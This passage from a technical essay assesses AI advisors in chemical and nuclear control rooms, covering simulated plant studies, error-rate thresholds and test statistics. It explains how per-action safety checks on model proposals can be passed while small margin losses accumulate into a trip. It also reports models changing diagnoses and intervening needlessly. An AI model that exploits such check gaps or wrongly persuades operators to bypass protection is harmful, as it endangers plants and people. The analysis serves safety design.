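| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

In all 15 dangerous episodes, the main model kept the plant running and named the fault. A simple rule table with the same information and actions available also kept the plant running every time, but named the fault in only 2 of 15. Its rules came from ordinary alarm practice, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical. They were enough because the two protective functions, which basic control leaves off, could solve every dangerous scenario. The model's perfect score for plant outcome is therefore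 weak evidence that it reasoned well, and its diagnoses are better evidence.

Even so, the score of 15 out of 15 depends on a lenient rule. The study counted an episode as correct if the model named the right fault at any point in up to twelve consultations, even if it later gave a different diagnosis. Its final diagnoses were right less often. An operator who saw several diagnoses would have to decide which one to believe. The study always counted an answer of "unknown" as wrong.

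The main model also reduced production in exchange for safety. In the dangerous episodes it fed in about 19% less reactant than the engineers' control system did, which slightly lowered the peak pressure. In one product-grade scenario it took no action in any of the three runs. The summary gave the target and the measured grade but not the difference between them. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade in every run, but a real plant could easily leave out something just as simple.

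All four model configurations often intervened when the plant was healthy, in 42 of 60 such episodes overall. Only one of those interventions led to a trip, but an advisor that recommended changes in 70% of the cases that needed none would waste attention and soon lose the crew's trust.

Alhazmi made no comparison with human operators, and 39 successes can't show that failures are rare. Such a comparison looks feasible, since Ung (2025) built an open-access simulator based on the same Tennessee Eastman process to study how operators work with AI diagnostic tools, including tools that give wrong recommendations.

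### What happened without the checks

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with the main model, first without the simulation check and then with no checks on its proposals. The plant stayed within limits in every episode both times. In the original run, the simulation check had rejected no proposals, and the fixed limits had rejected three, all of them at or barely past a limit.

Alhazmi concludes that the good results came from the model's own decisions and that the checks are an independent layer of protection. That is fair for this model, but even without the checks, it could choose only from the restricted list of actions and could consult the simulator first. The fixed limits rejected between 10 and 27 proposals from each of the other three configurations, which Alhazmi did not run without checks.

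### OperAItor

The OperAItor study, from Imperial College London in November 2026, tested checks with weaker models and harder faults. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has 11 protective interlocks that the models can't override. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a tripped pump, a biased sensor or a loss of cooling. The plant stopped in 18 of them when no agent intervened.

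They then tried four small language models with five checking arrangements. The fixed rules came from the ADMITBench framework, which they had both helped write. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

| Model | No check | Review by a language model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
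| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the top row, the model could act every five minutes while the fault was detectable. In the other rows, it acted once at the start of an event and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

In this second arrangement, GPT-5 nano, Qwen and Mistral had five to eight stops with checks and seven each without them. Most of the improvement from the 18 stops without an agent therefore came from adding the agent. Checks helped much more with Llama, and with GPT-5 nano when it could act repeatedly. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

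Review by a language model made the outcome worse in two of the five rows. The reviewer was a second call to the model that had made the proposal, so it may have made the same mistake. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, its reviewer approved some actions that preceded trips and rejected others that might have kept the plant running.

The fixed rules required Llama to record its evidence, the hazard and the relevant procedure steps, which may have led it to a useful action. Without checks, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules did not reliably reject bad actions. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested them on 20 deliberately bad proposals, they blocked 12.

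Checking also takes time. With GPT-5 nano in the second arrangement, a decision took about 8 seconds without a check, 28 seconds with the fixed rules and 118 seconds with simulation. The simulated plant was paused during each decision, so the delay did no harm. In the two-minute pressurizer event, the simulation check would finish at about the moment the reactor tripped.

### Why the studies differ on the value of checking

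Like a citation checker, a check on actions is more useful when the model makes more mistakes. For example, a check might stop 80% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. Out of 100 proposals, it would stop about one bad action and five good ones if 1 proposal was bad, but 24 bad actions and three or four good ones if 30 were bad. In the SABIC study, Sonnet 5 was close to the first case and Llama was closer to the second.

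The models also had a better chance of succeeding in SABIC's dangerous scenarios, where the list of actions always included a remedy. In four OperAItor scenarios, the plant lost condenser cooling, and an offline search found no single permitted action that would have kept it within its limits. A check that rejects bad actions can't provide a good one when none is available. Nearly every configuration failed in three other scenarios, which involved a leaking drum. These seven scenarios probably explain why the number 7 appears so often in the table.

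OperAItor's simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, including its active faults, but no real plant will have such a copy. SABIC's simulator, by contrast, was not given the true disturbance.

Sonnet 5's results without checks are therefore a poor reason to leave checks out of a real plant, where the faults may be harder and the simulator less accurate. A stronger model should need the checks less often, but operators can't know in advance which events will require them.

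### How safe steps can add up to a trip

In the SABIC study, three of the 156 episodes with a model ended in a trip. In all three, the actions that led to the trip had passed the checks.

Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a problem with the mix of reactants for a sticking valve. It kept correcting targets while the disturbance continued, and the stripping column overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the same episode correctly and cut production in stages. GLM-5.2 caused another trip by responding to a disturbance that would have settled on its own, and the column ran low after 16.5 hours. In the last case, GLM-5.2 first diagnosed the problem correctly, then switched to diagnosing a loss of feed that had not happened. Its further corrections overfilled the column.

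The checks missed these sequences partly because they evaluate each action separately. Suppose the safety margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the trip limit. OperAItor's combined check lets an action reduce the margin by up to 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Five actions that each reduce it by 0.19 would all pass, because the baseline for each comparison includes the effects of earlier actions. The margin would then be 1 − 5 × 0.19 = 0.05, and an ordinary disturbance could trip the plant.

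A simulation can also miss harm that comes after it ends. SABIC's ran for six hours, and the two trips with published times came well after that. If a tank is 50% full and an action makes the level rise by 6 percentage points an hour, the tank will be 86% full after six hours and the action will pass. The tank will overflow a little over two hours later. Later checks may not help much, because they compare each new action with leaving things as they are. In the SABIC study, once the plant was heading for a trip, an action that did nothing to prevent it could still pass if it didn't bring the trip forward by more than six minutes.

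Interventions can also cause trouble in another part of the plant. In one OperAItor scenario, a hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity, and GPT-5 nano, running without a check, repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target. Each command was within its permitted range. The plant stopped after about 237 minutes because a drum in the distillation section had run low. The vent had already recovered by then.

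Alhazmi suggests checking the whole course of an event instead of single actions. For example, a check could compare the plant with its state at the start of the event and call for a human review once the total loss of margin passes a set amount. Software could also warn the crew whenever the model changes its diagnosis, which would have drawn attention to GLM-5.2's switch. An operator who approves recommendations one by one can also miss the accumulated loss of margin, so the advisor's screen should list the changes already made and show their combined effect.

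## What error rate would be acceptable when operators act on the advice?

The acceptable error rate depends on the harm that wrong advice could cause, so 5% could be excellent for some advice and far too high for other advice. A crew wrongly advised to compare four pressure sensors loses a few seconds, but one wrongly advised to cut back emergency cooling may repeat the mistake made at Three Mile Island. The acceptable rate also depends on how common the event is and how well the crew would do without help.

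### The action threshold

Suppose an advisor warns of a leak and recommends a shutdown. Let *p* be the probability that the leak is real, *C*ᵤ the cost of a needless shutdown, and *C*ₘ the extra cost of failing to shut down when the leak is real. Shutting down has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*ᵤ, and carrying on has an expected loss of *pC*ₘ. Shutting down is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*C*ᵤ < *pC*ₘ

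which is the same as

*p* > *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₘ)

If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and a missed leak costs $99 million, the crew should shut down whenever the chance of a real leak is above 1%. They should therefore act on a warning even if 98 out of 100 such warnings are false. The invented costs below show how much this threshold varies between actions.

| Advice | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act | Act if the probability exceeds |
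|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the four pressure sensors | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Shut down the plant | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Switch to the standby pump | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Cut back emergency cooling | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

Advice that is right 95% of the time is good enough for the first three actions in the table but far too unreliable for the fourth. Taking that action needlessly could melt the core, while failing to take it when needed might only overfill the cooling circuit.

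People will disagree about these costs, especially if they include injuries, but the decision is often the same over a wide range of costs. Doubling the cost of a missed leak to $198 million only lowers the shutdown threshold from 1% to 0.5%. Estimating *p* is usually harder, because the advisor's stated confidence may be too high and its average accuracy is a poor guide to any one warning.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

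Consider an advisor that checks continuously for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 95% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, there are 100 real faults, and the advisor detects 95 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy checks. The chance that a warning is true is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The advisor is still right in 99% of all checks, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. Software that never gave a warning would be right in 99.9% of the same checks.

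Better detection would barely raise the share of warnings that are true, which would still be about 9% if the advisor caught all 100 faults. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

The same advisor's warnings are much more likely to be true if the crew consults it only after an alarm. If the fault is present in one of every five such cases, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, 96% of the warnings will be true. A plant therefore can't judge whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable without knowing when the crew will consult the advisor.

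A second reading can also help. In the earlier pressurizer example, sensors were 30 times as likely to disagree with a sensor fault as with a leak. A reading that strong would raise the probability of a rare fault from 9% to about 74%, if it came from an instrument the advisor had not already used.

### Acting, checking or carrying on

Operators can often gather more information before they decide. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulated this choice without human participants. A single number represented the state of the plant. The number started at 50 and moved at random, and an accident occurred if it passed 100. A simulated AI looked two steps ahead and warned of danger, but it also gave a warning in 30% of steps regardless of the plant's state.

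The simulated operator had only a rough estimate of the number. After a warning, the operator carried on if the estimate was below a lower cut-off and stopped the plant if it was above an upper one. If it was between the two, the operator took one cautious step to learn more. Venger and Dozortsev looked for the cut-offs that gave the highest score with no more than 0.05 accidents per 1,000 steps.

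| | Safer process | More dangerous process |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats per 1,000 steps | 1.41 | 2.64 |
| Steps in which the AI could not warn | None | 20% |
| Operator's estimate | Accurate | Five times less accurate |
| Best strategy when checking is cheap | Carry on up to 75, stop above 85 | Carry on up to 60, stop above 70 |
| Accidents per 1,000 steps | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The more dangerous process needed earlier checks and earlier stops. When checking was expensive, the best strategy for that process was to skip the checks and stop whenever the estimate passed 65. An operator who took the AI's silence as proof of safety had too many accidents (0.11 per 1,000 steps) even with the most cautious cut-offs.

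Venger and Dozortsev conclude that the best strategy depends on how quickly the hazard develops and how often the AI misses threats or gives false alarms. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate these effects because the two processes differed in several ways and the false-alarm setting was 30% in both. Nearly all the points also came from a reward for ignoring false alarms, which favours bold strategies. The cut-offs are therefore not a reliable guide for a real plant.

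The effort of checking advice also matters in the control room, where operators can glance at the other pressure sensors far more easily than they can read a long document.

### How often operators err without an advisor

Risk analysts describe human performance with a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails a defined task under stated conditions. The NRC's analysts estimate it with SPAR-H, a method that divides a task into diagnosis, which includes all the thinking, and action, which is carrying out the decision. SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, according to its 2005 manual by Gertman and colleagues. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) says the figure for action comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button.

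Analysts then multiply these figures to reflect the conditions. High stress doubles the error probability, extreme stress multiplies it by five, and barely enough time multiplies it by ten. Extra time for the diagnosis (more than 30 minutes, and more than the task normally needs) divides the diagnosis figure by ten. If there isn't enough time to do the task, analysts using SPAR-H treat failure as certain.

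The chance of an error in either part is the sum of the two probabilities minus their product. The table below assumes that the crew always has enough time for the action itself.

| Conditions | Diagnosis | Action | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to diagnose | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Normal | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| High stress | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| High stress, barely enough time to diagnose | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
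| Extreme stress, barely enough time to diagnose | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The same crew could therefore fail twice in 1,000 slow events and once in every two fast and frightening ones. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against counting one problem twice. If lack of time is the only source of stress, the analyst should apply only one multiplier. Contradictory readings or a threat to the plant could justify the second. An event the crew has practised may count as normal even if it makes them anxious.

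These probabilities are estimates based on standard factors, so a particular plant's crews may do better or worse. Whaley and colleagues expect most errors after the start of an event to have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.0001. They suggest never assigning a single error a probability below 0.00001, because at that level unlikely causes that the analysis ignores start to matter. One such cause is a fatal heart attack, which has about a one in a million chance of happening in any given hour to a man in his forties. The same limit would be sensible for a crew with an advisor.

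A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This division could make it clearer where an advisor helps, such as in understanding a fault rather than noticing it.

### One failure in ten for answering an alarm

Chemical plants often use a simpler estimate. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that each safeguard also fails. Suppose a control failure happens once in ten years, operators fail to correct it one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is

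0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The usual allowance for an operator's response to an alarm is the 0.1 in the middle, which engineers call one credit.

Operators usually get that credit only if they have at least 20 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and finish the response, according to *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011). Some companies accept ten or even five minutes if everything happens in the control room. A crew with two minutes before a trip would get no credit under any of these limits. Even with ideal training, procedures and equipment, Bridges and Clark would expect a failure probability of about 0.05, which LOPA rounds up to 0.1.

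*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether a response deserves the credit. The tool estimates decision time separately from the time for corrective action. The time an operator spends waiting for and reading an advisor's answer would have to fit within the decision time.

Some evidence from working plants suggests that trained operators can meet the standard. Bridges and Clark report drills at three chemical companies in which a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, and the operator had to respond correctly in time. Operators passed all 98 tests, averaging about 2 to 7 minutes depending on the alarm.

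If the 98 tests were independent, the absence of failures would mean that the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Bridges and Clark advise doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would give about 6%, still within the credit. But operators learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether they would have noticed it among many others. The tests also repeated the same few alarms, which makes them weaker evidence than 98 independent tests would be.

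*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, also allows credit for reducing risk by a factor of at most ten when the alarm comes through the ordinary control system. The operators must have practised the response, and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure started the event. In the pressurizer example, a warning based only on the broken sensor would not count as reducing the risk.

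The same guidance covers software that helps operators notice a stuck tank gauge or an unexpected movement of fuel. This software doesn't count as a separate layer of protection, because the same operator still has to respond. At most, it can support the reliability the plant claims for that operator. An AI advisor should be treated the same way, because giving separate credits to the operator and the advisor would count one decision twice.

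### The break-even error rate

To use the earlier break-even formula, a plant has to know how often its crew decides correctly with right advice and with wrong advice. Both rates depend on how the crew treats the advice. Let *h* be the chance that the crew errs unaided and *e* the chance that the advisor is wrong. The crew catches and rejects wrong advice with probability *d*, and mistakenly rejects right advice with probability *r*. After rejecting advice, the crew relies on its own judgment, which is wrong with probability *h*. The error rate with the advisor is then

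*e*[(1 − *d*) + *dh*] + (1 − *e*)*rh*

The first part covers wrong advice. The crew either follows it or rejects it and then may err independently. The second part covers right advice that the crew rejects before making its own mistake. The advisor helps if this is below *h*, which means that

*e* < *h*(1 − *r*) / [1 − *d* + *h*(*d* − *r*)]

If a crew catches half of all wrong advice (*d* = 0.5), rejects 5% of right advice (*r* = 0.05) and errs 10% of the time unaided, the advisor helps as long as its error rate is below about 17%. If the same crew erred only 1% of the time unaided, the advisor's error rate would have to be below about 1.9%.

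An advisor with a 5% error rate would therefore help the first crew and harm the second. In 1,000 events it would give wrong advice 50 times, and each crew would follow the wrong advice 25 times. Including the mistakes made after a crew rejects advice, the first crew would make about 32 errors instead of 100, and the second would make about 26 instead of 10.

The table gives the break-even rate for other crews, again with 5% of right advice rejected.

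| Crew's unaided error rate | Catches 25% of wrong advice | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 32% | 70% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 51% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.38% | 1.9% |

The first row matches the SPAR-H estimate for a stressful event with barely enough time, and the last row matches the estimate for a slow event with time to spare. An imperfect advisor appears most useful in the first case, but only if the crew can read and check its advice in time. In the slow event, the crew has time to use the advice but needs it less.

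The catch rate is the least certain number in the formula. It was 79% in one of the earlier life-support experiments and 25% in the other, and it tends to fall as an advisor improves. An advisor with a 1% error rate would cut a skilled crew's error rate from 1% to 0.55% if the crew caught half of the advisor's mistakes, but only to 0.95% if the crew caught one in ten.

Measured error rates on plant questions range from a few per cent to more than half. Some are below the 17% break-even and others above it, and most are above 1.9%. None is a measurement of *e* for a live event, but they suggest that a plant shouldn't assume its advisor is good enough for a highly reliable crew.

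### When the crew and the advisor make the same mistake

The formula assumes that the crew is no more likely to err when the advisor is wrong than when it is right. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because a failed sensor or an ambiguous procedure could mislead both, and an unusual fault may be hard for both to recognise.

Whaley and colleagues describe the same problem between people. Their mistakes become linked when they share one wrong picture of the event, often because they are all using the same readings. A second person checking the work may not break the link, particularly if the two know and trust each other and the check has no written form. New information that contradicts the shared picture can break the link.

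To allow for linked mistakes, let *h*₁ be the crew's own error rate when the advisor is wrong and *h*₂ its rate when the advisor is right. The formula becomes

*e*[(1 − *d*) + *dh*₁] + (1 − *e*)*rh*₂

Suppose the crew and the advisor are each wrong 10% of the time, and the crew catches half of the wrong advice. If their errors are independent, the error rate with the advisor is 6.0%. For "high" dependence between two human errors, the SPAR-H manual raises the probability of the second error from *h* to (1 + *h*)/2. Applying that formula here would make the crew's own error rate 55% when the advisor is wrong (*h*₁). To keep the crew's overall rate at 10%, its own error rate when the advisor is right (*h*₂) must then be 5%. With this dependence, the error rate with the advisor rises to 8.0%.

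A crew that shares the advisor's mistake will probably be worse at spotting it. If the crew catches only one wrong answer in ten, the error rate rises to 9.8%, almost the same as with no advisor. SPAR-H's formula was made for people, so these figures only illustrate the risk. A plant would need to know how often the advisor is right in the cases its crews get wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show.

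Time spent on the advice can also make it harder for the crew to fall back on its own judgment. Suppose a crew and its advisor each have a 1% error rate, and the crew catches half of the advisor's mistakes and rejects 5% of its right answers. The first formula gives an overall error rate of 0.55%. But if reading and rejecting advice leaves barely enough time for a diagnosis, the crew's error rate after rejecting advice would rise to 10% under SPAR-H. The overall rate would then be about 1.05%, slightly worse than without the advisor.

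Long-term use might have a similar effect. *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) reviewed research on automated vehicles and ships. People made more errors when taking over control if the automation handled more situations and they had monitored it for longer. An advisor that leaves every action to the crew may cause fewer such errors, but plant managers still can't assume that *h* will stay at its present level.

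### When following bad advice does more damage

So far, every error has counted the same, whatever damage it does. If following wrong advice does *k* times as much damage as the crew's own average mistake, the break-even condition becomes

*e* < *h*(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *d*)*k* + *h*(*d* − *r*)]

Making the advisor's errors ten times as damaging lowers the break-even error rate from 17% to 1.9% for the crew that errs 10% of the time unaided, and from 1.9% to 0.19% for the crew that errs 1% of the time.

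The gap could be much larger if an advisor talks operators into overriding automatic protection. In the earlier example with three layers, the accident frequency was 0.0001 per year. Imagine that an advisor prevents every ordinary operator error, but in 1% of control failures it persuades the crew both to make the wrong response and to block the safety instrumented system. The new frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

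The accident rate has risen tenfold even though the operators now fail in 1% of events instead of 10%. A test that counted only wrong decisions would show a large improvement.

A plant should set a separate acceptable error rate for each kind of advice. It could tolerate a high rate of needless suggestions to check another gauge, since each check takes little effort. The limit for wrong instructions to close a valve should be lower, and it depends on whether the automatic protection would still work with that valve closed.

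### Present performance or a stricter standard?

People already make serious mistakes in plants, which is the best argument for comparing an advisor with present performance. Risk assessments of Korean nuclear plants attribute 44% of the expected frequency of core damage to human error, according to Kang and Lee's *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*. That figure depends partly on estimated human error probabilities, so it isn't a count of accidents, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement. If an advisor would reduce wrong decisions from 100 to 32 per 1,000 events, rejecting it because it sometimes errs would leave 68 avoidable mistakes per 1,000 events.

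Plants already accept imperfect safeguards. Process Improvement Institute (2026), the consultancy behind the alarm-response drills, notes that many organisations hesitate to rely on people because people make mistakes, but that instrumented systems fail too. Operators can also prevent needless shutdowns, and a good advisor could help them do so more often.

But an advisor can look better than present performance because present performance is poor. In one example from Bridges and Clark, operators responding to a high temperature in a chemical storage tank had to coordinate with colleagues by phone or radio, and the estimated probability of failure was 0.047. Letting one control-room operator start the water spray and watch the result on video lowered the estimate to 0.005, without AI. If a plant can afford such a change, the advisor should have to outperform the improved arrangement.

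A tired operator affects one control room, but a wrong passage in a shared document store or a flaw in a new version of the model could mislead every plant that uses it, perhaps for months. Average error rates hide this difference because they count the same mistake at 100 plants as equal to 100 separate mistakes, which are easier for an industry to notice and contain.

Uncertainty is another reason to require an advisor's error rate to be some margin below break-even. Suppose a plant estimates that a crew's unaided error rate is 10% and that crews catch 50% of the advisor's mistakes. The break-even rate is then 17%, so the plant chooses an advisor with a 15% error rate. If crews actually catch only 25% of its mistakes, the break-even rate is 12%, and crews make more errors with the advisor than without it.

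The crew's present performance is a sensible minimum for each type of event, as long as the comparison accounts for how serious the errors are and the crew is allowed its best existing tools. The advisor should beat that minimum even on a pessimistic estimate of how many of its mistakes the crew will catch. An advisor used to look up procedures during a slow fault might meet this standard with an error rate of several per cent, if staff open the cited page and catch nearly all of its mistakes. Advice to override a protective system would need to be right about 99% of the time under the invented costs above, and more often if the possible accident is worse. The advisor should not give such advice until someone has measured that reliability in the events concerned.

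## How could a plant show that an advisor is reliable enough?

Once a plant has chosen an acceptable error rate for a kind of advice, it has to show that its advisor meets that rate. Testing can show this for moderate rates, such as one wrong answer in 100, if the test questions resemble the ones operators will ask. For much lower rates, the number of tests needed becomes impractical, and the plant has to rely on other safeguards.

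### How many tests it takes

Suppose an advisor gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the answer is close to

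95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

If an advisor makes no mistakes in 300 tests, the upper bound on its true error rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. An advisor with an error rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no mistakes | Tests needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
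| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A claim of no dangerous errors, like the one about the field work at Diablo Canyon, therefore means little without the number of tests. The upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 14% after 20 questions with no dangerous errors, and 0.15% after 2,000.

A strict test also fails many good advisors. If a plant requires 299 answers without a mistake, an advisor with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, will pass only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will pass 74% of the time. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer, but somebody has to mark the extra answers. At ten minutes each, 300 answers take 50 hours to mark and 3,000 take 500.

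The plant should set the number of questions and the permitted mistakes before testing starts. If the supplier corrects the failed answers and repeats the same test, the second result is weak evidence of reliability. New questions are better, but each new attempt still gives the advisor another chance to pass by luck. If its error rate stays at 1%, an advisor has a 5% chance of passing one 299-question test with no mistakes permitted, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

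Mistakes in marking also weaken the result. If the markers miss one wrong answer in five, the plant needs about 375 tests with no wrong answers found to reach an upper bound of 1% on the error rate.

### Tests that repeat each other

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but many are not. In the SABIC experiment, for example, the main model kept a simulated plant within limits in 39 of 39 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7%. But they consisted of 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. If a model that handles a scenario once will always handle it, there are only 13 independent tests and the bound is about 21%.

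The truth is probably somewhere in between. When tests come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, a common approximation is

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* = 0.5, the 39 episodes are equivalent to about 20 independent tests, which gives an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. Only five of the 13 scenarios were dangerous, and counting one success for each gives an upper bound of 45%.

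Rewording a question has the same effect. A bank of 300 questions might contain 60 topics with five phrasings each. Testing the phrasings is useful because wording affects the search, but it doesn't show how the advisor would do on topics outside those 60.

### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Engineers debated this question about ordinary software long before language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation rules called for fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates.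 Multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming this would take as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the SABIC model, the equivalent calculation gives a 51% chance of another 39 successes in a row.

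The same difficulty arises with nuclear safety functions. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, compares AI engineers who are satisfied with 94% correct answers to nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. Running the three million tests needed to show such a rate would take almost six years at one test a minute, day and night. Writing three million different abnormal events would also be very hard.

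However, the advisor doesn't have to meet that figure alone. The crew and the automatic protection are there to keep a wrong answer from causing an accident, and in a well-designed plant neither may depend on the advisor. Bye describes designs in which the safety claim relies on conventional systems while the AI works within fixed limits. A plant could then try to show an error rate of 1% for the advisor, which is feasible, and rely on equipment that engineers know how to analyse to achieve the much lower rates.

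### Where GAINE fits

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Idaho National Laboratory that plants can use to check a test programme for gaps. The framework divides the life of a language model into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, evaluators can verify that the system is built correctly, validate that it works as intended, or benchmark it against alternatives. Software can do part of each evaluation and people the rest, which gives 24 categories of testing.

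The steps of a programme for an operators' advisor would fit roughly as follows.

| Step | Phase and type in GAINE | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of scans, labels and revisions | Data, verification | Software and document specialists |
| Questions in operators' own words | Development, validation | Plant experts |
| Superseded and missing documents | Deployment, verification | Software, with expert samples |
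| Crews with and without the advisor | Deployment, benchmarking | Crew performance |
| Silent running beside live operations | Deployment, benchmarking | Event reviewers |
| Retest after a change | Monitoring, verification | Software, then experts |
| Review of answers in use | Monitoring, validation | Users and engineers |

GAINE lists kinds of evaluation but doesn't give specific measures or pass marks, so a plant could fill in every box and still approve a poor advisor. Boring and colleagues plan further guidance on measures. They also let plants skip boxes when the risk is low, such as for a minor update to a well-tested tool.

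Researchers who tested MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search NRC documents, found that good scores on automated tests didn't always go with good results in use. Their strongest practical advice is to keep software scores separate from human judgments. They consider human experts particularly necessary for finding plausible wrong answers and faults that appear only in certain contexts.

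### Questions, traps and rare events

The best test questions are the ones operators actually type or ask colleagues, including abbreviations, nicknames and spelling mistakes. People who did not build the advisor should write the reference answers, and the supplier should not see the questions in advance. Independence from suppliers also matters for industry-wide benchmarks. American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* describes a plan by Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory to develop tests for nuclear AI. Shared tests would make products easier to compare, but they can't cover each station's own documents, and a supplier that helps to write them has an advantage.

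Some test questions should have no valid answer in the documents. Testers can create these by removing the current procedure from a copy of the document store and leaving the old revision or the sister unit's version in place. The advisor should then decline to answer. An advisor that always declined would pass all of these tests, so the plant also has to limit how often it may decline questions that the documents do answer.

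A random sample of everyday questions would contain too few about abnormal events. If these make up 2% of the total, a sample of 300 will include about six, and six correct answers leave a bound of 39%. The plant needs a separate, larger test for them. How much larger depends on the possible damage. If category *i* makes up a share *fᵢ* of the questions, has an error rate *eᵢ* and causes average harm *cᵢ* per error, then

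average harm per question = Σ *fᵢeᵢcᵢ*

In an invented example, 2% of the questions put to an advisor concern abnormal events and the rest are routine. The advisor gets 3% of each kind wrong, and an error during an abnormal event does 500 times as much harm as a routine one. Abnormal events then account for 91% of the harm, so most of the testing effort should go to questions about them.

### Crews in a simulator

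Crew trials can't cover as many questions as automated tests, which can run to thousands. A plant can therefore use automated tests on documents and simulated data to measure the advisor's error rate, and separately insert errors into the training simulator to measure how often crews follow bad advice.

Suppose the advisor answers 299 abnormal-event questions without a mistake, so its error rate is probably below 1%. In the simulator, 40 crews each receive one planted error, and ten follow it. The upper bound on the share of crews that follow bad advice is then about 39%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.39%, so fewer than four consultations in 1,000 should end with a crew following wrong advice. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, which leaves at least 90% confidence in the result. The result will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

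The NRC already has experience with suitable methods. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two studies of simulated emergency procedures in which participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews. The studies compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The researchers measured workload, trust, accuracy, response time, dependence on the automation, and brain and heart activity.

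More automation sped up some responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels of automation. Participants' trust in automation before the study predicted how they used it, so a trial of an advisor should measure that trust at the start. Physiological measurements also detected effects that the questionnaires missed.

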